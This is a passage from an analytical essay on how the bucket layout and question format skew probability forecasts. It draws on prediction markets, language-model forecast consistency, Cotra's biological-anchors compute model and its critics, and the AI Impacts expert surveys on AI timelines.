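The weights for finance and sports are higher than any in Ding and Feldman's replication or the American inflation experiment, where the highest was 53 percent. Trading did not remove the bias, though the calculation assumes that each group's prices added up to 100 percent. If traders overpaid for every contract, two contracts would cost more than one even without a pull towards equal shares.

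The effect here was largest in finance, whereas Ding and Feldman found weak effects when they asked people about share prices without showing them any ranges. Traders may also have known less about future financial values than about the local weather.

The two groups traded separately, so nobody could profit by buying the merged range from one group and selling its parts to the other. On a public site, traders can do this only if the same quantity appears under more than one bucket layout. Otherwise, a trader who suspects that a range is overpriced has to bet on her own estimate and wait for the result.

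The second experiment lasted several weeks and involved 456 people, who traded on basketball playoff wins and World Cup goals. For example, some people could bet on the Miami Heat winning 4–7 games or 8–11 games, while others had one contract for 4–11. The probabilities people gave the split ranges added up to more than the probability for the merged range, by a median of 20 percentage points in basketball and 15 in football. These figures are for individual beliefs, not market prices, but they show that the effect can last beyond a short laboratory session.

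Sonnemann and colleagues also studied 153 markets that Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs ran on economic statistics. Prices predicted the statistics adequately but were biased towards equal probabilities for all the ranges. In data on 6.3 million starts in horse races, bettors gave long shots higher chances when fewer horses were running. This is consistent with the same bias, since an equal share is 20 percent in a field of five but 9 percent in a field of eleven.

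Nobody varied the layout in either dataset, and small races may differ from large ones in other ways. Sonnemann and colleagues reply that other theories might explain any one of their four results, but not all four. The two experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled how the ranges were divided.

### Public markets that sell ranges

More recent data come from Polymarket, the site with the market on Musk's tweets. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied 21,697 contracts on the highest daily temperature in ten cities. Each day's market usually had 7 to 11 ranges. A pull towards equal shares should make unlikely ranges too expensive and likely ones too cheap, although the layout of the ranges was not varied experimentally.

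Qiu and Qiu found that cheap contracts in temperature markets cost only about 0.9 percentage points too much two days before the temperature peaked. If a range is one of ten and has a 2 percent chance, an error of that size implies a weight of about 11 percent on equal shares, far below the weights in laboratory studies. Temperature traders can consult good public weather forecasts, so they have less need to rely on equal shares.

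The pattern reversed closer to the peak. Cheap contracts became slightly underpriced, and contracts costing 75 to 95 cents were about 10 points too expensive six hours before the peak. Qiu and Qiu suggest that traders first spread their attention over many unlikely temperatures and later become overconfident in the leading one. They would need data on individual traders to test this.

Small errors in the prices of unlikely ranges may last because correcting them isn't profitable. Qiu and Qiu calculated the return from betting against every contract priced at up to 10 cents between 30 and 48 hours before the peak. In July 2026, 97.8 percent of these bets would have won, but the strategy would have lost 0.23 percent after fees, because a winning bet earns at most 10 cents per contract and a losing one costs at least 90 cents. Betting against the favourites in the last 12 hours would have returned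 51 percent, but this figure comes from only 184 trades and leaves out some trading costs.

Other kinds of market give no better evidence of a general bias towards unlikely outcomes. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined prices across Polymarket and found that the errors for very unlikely outcomes never exceeded 0.53 percentage points. Some of these outcomes were overpriced and others underpriced. The errors were larger in the middle of the price range.

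This is evidence against the idea that every market exaggerates extreme outcomes, but small errors can still matter when buckets are logarithmic. In the opening example, where the forecast has a median of 10,000, adding half a percentage point to the bucket above 1 million would raise the mean by about 14 percent. Someone using the price to estimate an expected cost might notice this error even though a trader hardly would.

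Results from temperature markets may not carry over to epidemics or other very uncertain quantities. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 292 million trades on Polymarket and Kalshi and found that how accurate prices were as probabilities depended on the subject and the time left until the market settled. Daily temperatures also have a narrow range of plausible values, and their markets settle within days.

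Kalshi often sells contracts on thresholds instead of ranges. Angelini (2026) explains in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* how to turn the prices of these contracts into bucket probabilities. If "inflation above 0.2 percent" costs 70 cents and "above 0.3 percent" costs 45 cents, the difference implies a 25 percent chance that inflation will be between 0.2 and 0.3 percent. Out-of-date prices sometimes imply a negative probability, which Angelini replaces with zero before rescaling the rest to add up to 100 percent.

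Angelini's method gave fairly accurate averages. Across 46 monthly releases of US consumer inflation, the typical error of the market's mean was 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for repeating the previous month's figure. For open buckets, he assumes a value based on the width of the neighbouring bucket. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, recommend Kalshi's distributions to researchers and policymakers.

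Threshold contracts could, in theory, make forecasts depend less on the layout. Each contract has two outcomes, so its equal share is always 50 percent. In the weighted-average model with a weight of 0.3, a trader who believes there is a 10 percent chance of a number above 10,000 would price that threshold at 22 percent, however many higher thresholds the exchange added. With ranges, the forecaster in the earlier example gave 17 percent when there were three buckets and 27 percent when there were six. The threshold price is still far too high, and it would be less affected by the other contracts only if traders considered each one separately.

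### Language models as forecasters

Researchers have begun to ask language models for the same kinds of probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the next day's return for various stocks. They divided the returns into four buckets, with edges at zero and at one standard deviation above and below it. They asked about each bucket and every combination of two or three buckets, 14 events in all, usually in separate sessions so that a model couldn't see its earlier answers.

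A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Someone can make one against a forecaster whose probabilities are inconsistent, and Andrews and Sarkar measured inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. If each answer can move by up to a certain amount, this profit equals the smallest amount that lets the whole set become consistent. It averaged about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate.

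In one especially inconsistent set of answers, a model assigned 40 percent to a small fall, 38.3 percent to a small rise, and 81.7 percent to the two together. Partition dependence would normally make the combined probability lower than the sum of its parts, but here it was 3.4 percentage points higher. Andrews and Sarkar don't report which direction was more common.

Asking for all 14 probabilities at once almost eliminated the inconsistency in GPT-OSS-120B. This would help someone who needs a usable distribution, but the bucket layout could still affect the probabilities. Respondents to the inflation surveys also gave probabilities that added up to 100 percent, and their answers still changed when the researchers split or moved the buckets.

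Irrelevant numbers affected the model too. Its answers became significantly less consistent when the prompt included the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and even less consistent when the user guessed that the probability was about 70 percent. Andrews and Sarkar measured only consistency, so these results don't show whether the model's answers moved towards 70 percent, as anchoring would predict. Averaging repeated answers helped only slightly, because 95 percent of the answers were identical in all five runs. Averaging many runs of a model therefore can't be relied on to cancel out errors the way averaging many people's estimates can when their errors are independent.

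*Beyond Calibration* (2026) also found errors in the direction that partition dependence predicts. When two AI systems judged which of three labels applied to a case, both gave "A or B" a lower probability than the total they gave to A and B separately. The gap was 13.7 points for a system called Jev, close to the 14.9 points in the laboratory weather market, and 4.1 points for Qwen3.8-27B. However, the systems were judging named labels, not numerical ranges, and a label might bring to mind evidence that "10,000 to 100,000" would not.

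The randomised test of logarithmic buckets suggested earlier for people would be easier to run on language models, because a model can make each forecast in a new session, unaffected by its earlier answers. The results might not apply to people, but they would show whether changing the buckets changes the model's forecasts.

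## Expert models of the computing power advanced AI would need

Many forecasts of advanced AI rest on a probability distribution over training compute, largely because of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), a model whose widespread use would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she spread her probability over more than 20 orders of magnitude.

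Cotra built her distribution from arguments about brains and evolution, not by assigning probabilities to buckets, so her report can't provide direct evidence of partition dependence. But some of her choices closely resemble choosing buckets, and critics have argued about them for years.

### Six anchors and an open top

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains the method in a 2022 summary. Cotra first estimated how much computation a transformative model would need with the algorithms of 2020, then when a developer could afford that much. For the first step she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has several answers, which she called biological anchors:

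| Anchor | What it is based on | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network (three anchors) | Training a network that computes about as fast as a brain | 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 | 65%, including 30% for the middle one |
| Genome | The same speed, but with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
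| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are far too low | No value | 10% |

The evolution anchor assumes that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. The neural network anchors differ in their "effective horizon length", roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This could be a second of experience for one kind of task and years for another. Cotra named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty. Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers found the treatment of tasks the most contentious part of the analysis.

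The three neural network anchors are effectively logarithmic buckets. Cotra divided horizon lengths from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) into three ranges, each spanning a factor of 1,000, and used a log-uniform distribution for each.

The number of anchors could have affected the result if Cotra had felt a pull towards equal weights. If she had split her 90 percent equally among the six anchors, the overall median would be 3 × 10^34 FLOP, treating each anchor as a single point at its own median. If she had listed neural networks as one anchor instead of three, and divided its equal share among the three horizons, the overall median would fall to 10^33 FLOP.

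Cotra gave the six anchors unequal weights, ranging from 5 to 30 percent. These weights made the median fairly stable. The anchors below the middle neural network anchor hold about a third of the weight and the middle one holds another 30 percent, so the overall median falls within it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) notes that keeping only this anchor would barely change the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest ones cancel out.

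The highest anchor affects the mean more than the median. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* examines criticisms of this anchor. Some critics wanted to include the computation needed to simulate the environment in which animals evolved, which led to proposals of 10^45 and 10^60 FLOP. Moving an anchor with 10 percent of the weight from 10^41 to 10^60 would raise the average exponent by about two but would not change the median.

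The last 10 percent of the probability in Cotra's model works like a top bucket with no upper limit. The model gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Its median was 2052, but its 90th percentile was listed only as "after 2100", much as early Metaculus forecasts of the epidemic had quartiles of ">100k".

Cotra's lifetime anchor put a substantial share of its probability on amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing transformative AI. She therefore removed some probability from the low end of the combined distribution, a small adjustment that Matthew Barnett explains in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. The correction was sensible, and the mpox forecasters needed the same one when their curves gave probability to case totals lower than the number already reported.

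David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in April 2020, objected to what he called its "ecumenical" approach. A comment on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* raises the alternative of weighting each estimate by its precision. An extra anchor can widen the forecast under Cotra's method, which takes a weighted average of the distributions, but narrows it under precision weighting. For example, suppose two bell-shaped estimates are centred on 10^32 and 10^37 FLOP, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Cotra's method gives a combined standard deviation of 3.2 orders, while precision weighting gives 1.4 orders, centred on 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

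Precision weighting makes sense if the anchors are independent measurements of the same quantity. If they are rival theories, of which at most one is right, averaging their distributions is more appropriate. Cotra's anchors seem closer to rival theories, since the lifetime and evolution anchors can't both be nearly right. With her method, though, the choice of which theories to include partly determines how wide the forecast is.

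### Does 80 percent by +12 imply 40 percent by +6?

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) asked readers to imagine that computers had magically become 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) faster in 2016. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 with about 10^23 FLOP, so in this scenario it would have used about 10^35. Kokotajlo asked how likely it is that the ideas of 2020 would then have produced transformative AI.

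Cotra's median estimate was about 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, so she in effect gave a 50 percent chance that this much computing power would be enough. Kokotajlo thought the probability should be much higher. He calculated that someone who raised it to 80 percent, but otherwise kept the shape of Cotra's distribution, should expect transformative AI by the late 2030s.

Kokotajlo took this further in an exchange with Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Cotra had used. He argued that anyone who gave 80 percent to "within 12 orders of magnitude" should give at least 40 percent to "within six". Carlsmith objected that this seemed to require a log-uniform distribution, a much stronger assumption than avoiding a sharp peak near +12.

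Several shapes are compatible with 80 percent by +12:

| How the probability is spread | Chance within six orders |
|---|---|
| Log-uniform up to +12 | 40% |
| Rising steadily up to +12 | 20% |
| Bell-shaped, standard deviation of 3 orders | 12% |
| Bell-shaped, standard deviation of 4 orders | 25% |
| Bell-shaped, standard deviation of 6.2 orders | 40% |

The bell-shaped rows leave out values below GPT-3's level, which developers had already tried. So the 40 percent figure requires a distribution that is log-uniform or nearly as spread out, which means Carlsmith's suspicion was mostly right.

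Kokotajlo replied by drawing a grid in which each column stood for one more order of magnitude and each square for one percentage point. On it he drew the least "spiky" distribution he could that reached 80 percent by +12. In a version he showed to other critics, only 20 percent lay within the first six orders, and the columns dropped steeply after the twelfth. He asked why anyone would be so much more confident in +11 than in +13.

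A bell curve with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude avoids such a cliff. It makes +11 about 1.7 times as likely as +13, but puts only 12 percent of the probability within six orders. Kokotajlo's better argument is that this curve is overconfident, because it puts about two-thirds of the probability between +6 and +12. That seems a fair complaint about a quantity nobody understands well, but it still relies on the intuition that neighbouring orders of magnitude deserve similar probabilities, a mild form of the principle of indifference on a logarithmic scale.

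Carlsmith and Kokotajlo ended up fairly close. Carlsmith said he had read the claim too quickly, as a general rule that the +6 figure must be at least half the +12 figure. He accepted something close to the claim for a person who starts at 80 percent. His own figures were about 65 percent by +12 and 25 percent by +6. Kokotajlo thought the resulting 20 percent chance of advanced AI by 2030 was close enough to his own 50 percent for practical decisions, but Carlsmith thought the difference might well matter.

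A group of reviewers on LessWrong, an online forum, objected for a different reason. They argued that evidence that +12 would be enough has no bearing on whether +6 would be, just as showing that a project could succeed with a trillion dollars is no reason to think it could succeed with a million.

Kokotajlo answered that ruling out the high values must raise the probability of the values that remain. For example, someone might think a local bridge could need anywhere from 100 to a billion tons of steel. If they then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, they should rule out the largest amounts and become more confident in all the smaller ones, including 100 tons.

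One reviewer replied with a game involving two coins. You score 1 point if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 points when the second coin lands heads and 3 when it lands tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50, 25 and 25 percent. If you see that the second coin landed heads, you can't have scored 3, and all of that 25 percent moves to 2, while the chance of scoring 1 stays at 50 percent. Kokotajlo pointed out that seeing heads also rules out half the ways of scoring 1, so the ordinary rule still works. He asked whether anything similar was true of AI.

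Under Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, the ratio between the probabilities of "six orders of magnitude or fewer" and "seven to twelve" stays the same only if the new evidence is equally likely under both. Someone who thinks success within six orders would come mainly from a breakthrough that needs little compute should hardly raise the probability of such success on learning that brute force works at 12 orders. Someone who expects gradual returns to scale should raise it roughly in proportion. When an outcome rules out the top bucket of any forecast, an analyst who rescales the other buckets in proportion is assuming something about why the forecaster gave them those probabilities.

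### From orders of magnitude to years

Suppose today's largest training run uses C FLOP, transformative AI needs R, and effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year. Effective compute means computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so halving the FLOP needed for a given result counts the same as doubling the FLOP available. The date of transformative AI is then

date = today + (log R − log C) / g

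with logarithms to base 10. If the estimate of R is wrong by k orders of magnitude, log R is wrong by k, and the date is wrong by k/g years.

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. Together, these add about 0.39 orders of magnitude a year until the trends level off. At that rate, her 12 orders of magnitude would take 31 years, which is close to her median of 2052 even though this calculation ignores her limits on growth and a faster increase before 2025.

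Growth has since been much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at five times a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. For algorithms, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given result halves, which range from six to eight months. Epoch AI's own figure of eight months adds 0.45 orders a year. The table shows how far errors of different sizes would move the date:

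| Growth assumed | 1 order | 3 orders | 6 orders | 12 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 (0.39 a year) | 2.6 years | 7.7 years | 15 years | 31 years |
| Current training compute only (0.70) | 1.4 years | 4.3 years | 8.6 years | 17 years |
| Current compute and algorithms (1.15) | 0.9 years | 2.6 years | 5.2 years | 10 years |

A distortion of three orders of magnitude (OOMs) in the estimate of compute needed, whatever its cause, would have moved Cotra's date by almost eight years but would move a current forecast by less than three, because faster growth in compute covers the same difference in less time. Experts' estimates can differ by a similar amount. In the dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo said that his distribution of the compute needed was centred "a few OOMs lower" than Cotra's.

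Barnett's main criticism of Cotra was that she gave a distribution for the compute needed but single figures for prices, algorithms and spending, so her final dates did not reflect her uncertainty about growth (g). He also thought her price forecast was too optimistic, because prices had recently been halving only about every 3.5 years. Using that figure would add about three years to the time needed to grow by 12 orders of magnitude, the same delay as an error of one order of magnitude in the compute needed.

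The rate of algorithmic progress turned out to matter far more. If Cotra had assumed Epoch AI's current rate and kept her other figures, closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude would have taken about 17 years instead of 31. To get the same change by revising her estimate of the compute needed, she would have had to lower the whole distribution by more than five orders of magnitude.

Cotra warned that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study in which the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model halved about every 16 months, then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten identifies her treatment of algorithmic progress as the main reason her dates were too late, and estimates that effective compute actually grew 10.7-fold a year. It says that she and a later forecaster had assumed 3.6-fold growth a year, but her rates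 after 2025 imply only 2.5-fold.

Barnett thought that allowing for uncertainty about growth would make the forecast much wider, and that slower hardware progress would also move it later. But effective compute grew faster than Cotra had assumed, which moves the forecast earlier. Cotra's careful distribution over 20 orders of magnitude did little to protect the forecast from this error, because the assumed growth was a single estimate with no distribution.

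### If forecasters fill about six buckets

Nobody has tested whether experts on AI spread their probability over a fixed number of buckets. In the American inflation experiment, ordinary people gave some probability to about six buckets even when the buckets became much wider. The following calculation extrapolates from that result and assumes that someone forecasting the compute needed would behave the same way:

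| Width of each bucket | Range covered by six buckets | In years, at Cotra's rates | In years, at current rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.9 orders | 7 | 2.5 |
| Tenfold | 6 orders | 15 | 5 |
| Thousandfold | 18 orders | 46 | 16 |

If this held, changing the bucket width would change a forecast from "within a few years" to "any time in the next decade and a half" even if the forecaster's beliefs stayed the same. Experts who have spent months on the question would probably adjust to the width at least partly. When the buckets in the US survey were halved in width, the professional economists adjusted only slightly, using five buckets instead of four.

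Drawing tools can distort a published forecast. In 2023 one forecaster used Metaculus sliders to draw when he expected transformative AI, and his curve gave it a 2 percent chance before 2030. After criticism, he redrew the curve to give 5 percent, and later 18 percent. He explained that his underlying view had changed little. The sliders couldn't show a very low probability before 2027 followed by a rapid rise, so he had to choose which part of his forecast to draw inaccurately.

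### Later models

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median estimate earlier, to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept an estimate of the total compute needed and added a second quantity, the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. His best guess for that gap was four orders of magnitude. As effective compute grows across the gap, AI systems help with research, so growth speeds up and the later orders of magnitude take less time than the earlier ones.

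John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025, and his results offer a rough test of the k/g rule. Crox estimated that AI systems could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. This lowered the estimated compute needed for full automation of the economy by 3.7 orders of magnitude, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. At the model's original growth rate of about 0.4 orders a year, the rule predicts a date nine years earlier. The model's date moved eight years earlier, from 2040 to 2032.

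Astral Codex Ten attributes Crox's final date of about 2030 to Epoch AI's newer growth figures. Those figures alone brought the date forward only to late 2034, so the lower estimate of the compute needed contributed at least as much.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also includes a distribution of the compute needed. It starts from a theoretical argument that gives an upper bound, then favours lower values by scaling the distribution by 5/7 around 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so 10^32 becomes 10^30 and 10^39 becomes 10^35. This lowers the centre and makes the distribution 29 percent narrower on that scale. The upper bound is probably too high, which is a reason to lower the centre, but it's less clear why the distribution should also be narrower.

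Kokotajlo later helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* describes his main change to Cotra's method as replacing the biological anchors with his own estimates of the compute needed. One of the two methods in *AI 2027*'s timeline forecast used time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR, instead of compute requirements. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system can complete with a given success rate.

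The forecast's authors assumed that AI could do 15-minute tasks 80 percent of the time, then asked how long the tasks would have to be before AI could replace the people who write code for AI research. Nikola Jurkovic said a month and a half, and Eli Lifland said 10 years. Counting 2,000 working hours in a year, that is an 80-fold disagreement. Its effect depends on the assumed growth:

| Growth of the time horizon | Time to 1.5 months | Time to 10 years | Gap |
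|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months | 28 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 29 months | 37 months | 8 months |

Both authors gave about 40 percent to each kind of growth. In the second kind, the doubling times add up to no more than 45 months, however many doublings there are, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting point. One reader tested this by lowering the starting horizon by almost 11 orders of magnitude, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation still put the most likely arrival date in mid-2026, though its median moved out to 2035.

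The model did reduce the effect of uncertainty about the threshold, but mainly by assuming a growth curve that would reach almost any threshold within four years. The original version assumed that each doubling would take exactly 10 percent less time than the one before, the same kind of single figure that Barnett had criticised in Cotra's model. Lifland added uncertainty about this figure in a June 2025 revision. In early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the team guessed that AI would need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development, a much narrower range than the one between the two thresholds used in 2025.

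Trend-based models may still depend on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) plots OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its models, which have both grown exponentially at nearly the same rate. In the paper's theoretical model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so a slowdown in chips or spending would mean that models reach every threshold later. Forecasters who use such a model don't need a distribution over 20 orders of magnitude of FLOP, but they still have to decide which time horizon is long enough for advanced AI.

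The k/g rule would become almost irrelevant once AI took over AI research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow by about six orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation. At that rate, even a requirement of +12 orders of magnitude would be met only about a year later than one of +6.

### The low buckets that models have passed

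xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first known model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 3.7 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's.

Cotra's distribution is for the algorithms of 2020, so a comparison with her anchors has to count five years of better algorithms as well. The answer depends on how fast they improved:

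| Compute needed for the same result halved every | Grok 4 in 2020 terms |
|---|---|
| 2.5 years (Cotra's assumption) | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 16 months (the image-recognition study) | 7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 8 months (Epoch AI's estimate for language models) | 9 × 10^28 FLOP |

At the fastest of these rates, Grok 4 passed the median of the lifetime anchor and almost reached +6, the lower of the two points in the argument between Kokotajlo and Carlsmith. At the slower rates, it did not pass the median. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher estimate of algorithmic progress, 60-fold a year for models that match an earlier model's abilities, although a critic replied that the result depended on comparisons with a few models that had used compute inefficiently.

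If compute and algorithms keep improving at Epoch AI's rates, the largest models will reach the median of the short-horizon anchor in early 2028, the medium-horizon anchor in 2030, the long-horizon anchor in 2032 and the evolution anchor in 2036. These dates assume that spending keeps up. Crox expected growth in compute to slow by about 2030, when a single developer would need hundreds of billions of dollars for its next data centres.

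Cotra's horizon length measures how much data a model needs to learn from a change, not how long a task takes. Astral Codex Ten is therefore too quick to argue that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out because AI can do tasks that take people seconds and still isn't general intelligence. Even at the fastest rate in the table, Grok 4 was three orders of magnitude below that anchor's median.

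If the models trained so far are not enough for transformative AI, forecasters should remove the probability they gave to the first six orders of magnitude and rescale the rest in proportion. Carlsmith gave 25 percent to the first six and 40 percent to the next six, so the chance that the next six will be enough would rise to 40/75, or 53 percent. For someone who followed Kokotajlo's original claim and gave 40 percent to each range, it would rise to 67 percent.

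At current rates, the next six orders of magnitude would take about five years. The two forecasts are therefore closer than they were in relative terms, and both give better than even odds within a fairly short period. However, the LessWrong reviewers' objection also applies to the rescaling, in the opposite direction. A forecaster who had expected returns to scale to appear by +6 should also lower her probability for +7 and +8 if she saw less than she expected, and raise it if she saw more.

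## Expert surveys on when AI milestones will arrive

Some forecasters of advanced AI ask AI researchers for dates instead of estimating computing power. The best-known source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. The organisers invited researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15 percent. They assigned question formats at random, so the survey is also an experiment on how the format affects the dates researchers give.

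### Naming years or giving probabilities

Half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Grace and colleagues call this the fixed-probabilities framing, and it is the quantile format applied to dates. The other half received the fixed-years framing and gave the probability that the milestone would be feasible within 10 years, 20 years and a longer period. This is the probability format, because the three horizons divide the future into four buckets.

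The survey's main question used horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years. Each is double the one before, so they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The other questions used 50 years instead of 40. The even spacing was accidental, because the 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey that the organisers kept so that they could compare results over time.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mainly asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who named years gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving within 17 years, while the combined forecast of those who gave probabilities reached 50 percent after 34 years.

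The doubling doesn't come from the curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median raw answers, which show it too. The survey also asked other researchers about automating all occupations, and the table includes their answers:

| Milestone and chance | Researchers who named years | Researchers who gave probabilities |
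|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| All tasks, 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| All occupations, 10% | 40 years | 50 years |
| All occupations, 50% | 70 years | More than 50 years |

The same thing happened with milestones that are easier to picture, such as automating the work of a retail salesperson. The median researcher who gave probabilities saw a 50 percent chance of this happening within 20 years. About 85 percent of the researchers who named years expected a 50 percent chance by then.

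Fixed horizons also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, but Grace and colleagues give the size of the gap only for 2023. *Chance date bias*, by AI Impacts, reports that the effect appeared in 2016 among both AI experts and Mechanical Turk workers, who are paid to do small online jobs. It describes the curves from fixed horizons as "a little flatter". AI Impacts had not seen the effect outside these surveys and called the evidence for it modest.

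Partition dependence doesn't explain the gap between the two groups. With four buckets, equal shares would put 25 percent within 10 years, 50 percent within 20 and 75 percent within 40. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale from the answers of the researchers who named years gives roughly 30, 50 and 80 percent. If the other group held the same beliefs, a pull towards equal shares would barely have changed its answers, yet its medians were 10, 30 and 50 percent. Treating each horizon as a separate yes-or-no question doesn't explain the gap either, because a pull towards 50 percent would have raised the ten-year answer rather than lowered it.

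Perhaps people in both groups start from a small number and adjust too little, which would make forecasts too early when people give a number of years and too late when they give a probability. Researchers could check this by asking for the chance that a milestone will not have been reached in 20 years. If the explanation is right, that wording should produce earlier forecasts than asking for the chance that it will have been reached.

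Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate. Nobody can yet score a forecast about machines doing every task, and the survey didn't measure the researchers' beliefs in any other way. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had mostly expected less progress than occurred. But any format that makes forecasts earlier will score well when progress is fast, even if it distorts what people think, so this finding doesn't show that the format with the earlier dates captures beliefs more accurately.

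The survey's headline date therefore depends partly on a choice about how to weight the two question formats. Grace and colleagues weighted them equally, which produced a 50 percent chance by 2047. Using only the answers in which respondents named years would have moved that date to 2040, and using only those in which they gave probabilities would have moved it to 2057.

The 13-year fall from the 2022 survey's date of 2060 is more reliable, even though it is smaller than the 17-year gap between the formats. Both surveys mixed the two formats, so the format can't easily explain the fall. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

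### All tasks and all occupations

Changing the wording made a larger difference than changing the format. The question about occupations defined "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. All three surveys produced much later dates for this than for all tasks:

| Survey | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 50% chance | Gap | Gap at 10% chance |
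|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 11 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 21 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 10 years |

If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so a consistent forecaster should expect full automation of occupations no later than full automation of tasks. Grace and colleagues agree that the two dates should be close, but note that people could reasonably dispute how tasks relate to occupations.

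The scale can't account for most of this gap. Researchers who gave probabilities considered the same horizons, 10 and 20 years, for both questions. Their median chance within 20 years was 30 percent for all tasks and 2 percent for all occupations. The gap was just as clear among researchers who named years, whose median for an even chance was 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations.

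Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the gap. One is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, so the researchers asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. On average, researchers gave automation within 20 years a 34.7 percent chance when asked about tasks and a 12.3 percent chance when asked about occupations. For disruption to explain the whole gap, those asked about occupations would have had to expect, on average, a roughly 65 percent chance of a disruption large enough to prevent automation in that time.

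The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before the question about all occupations, researchers estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable, most often a computer or mathematical job, followed by a scientific one. Having just thought of a hard case, they might well give a late date for the whole list. Unlike the lists in the support theory experiments, this one may have made the event seem less likely, by reminding them of ways it could be delayed.

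Some people may also have thought about adoption, despite instructions to consider only feasibility. Others may have thought of physical work more when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. The survey can't separate these causes, because the wording, the condition about disruption and the preceding questions all changed together. Asking some researchers about the same specific occupations before the question about tasks would show how much the order matters.

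### From three answers to a headline year

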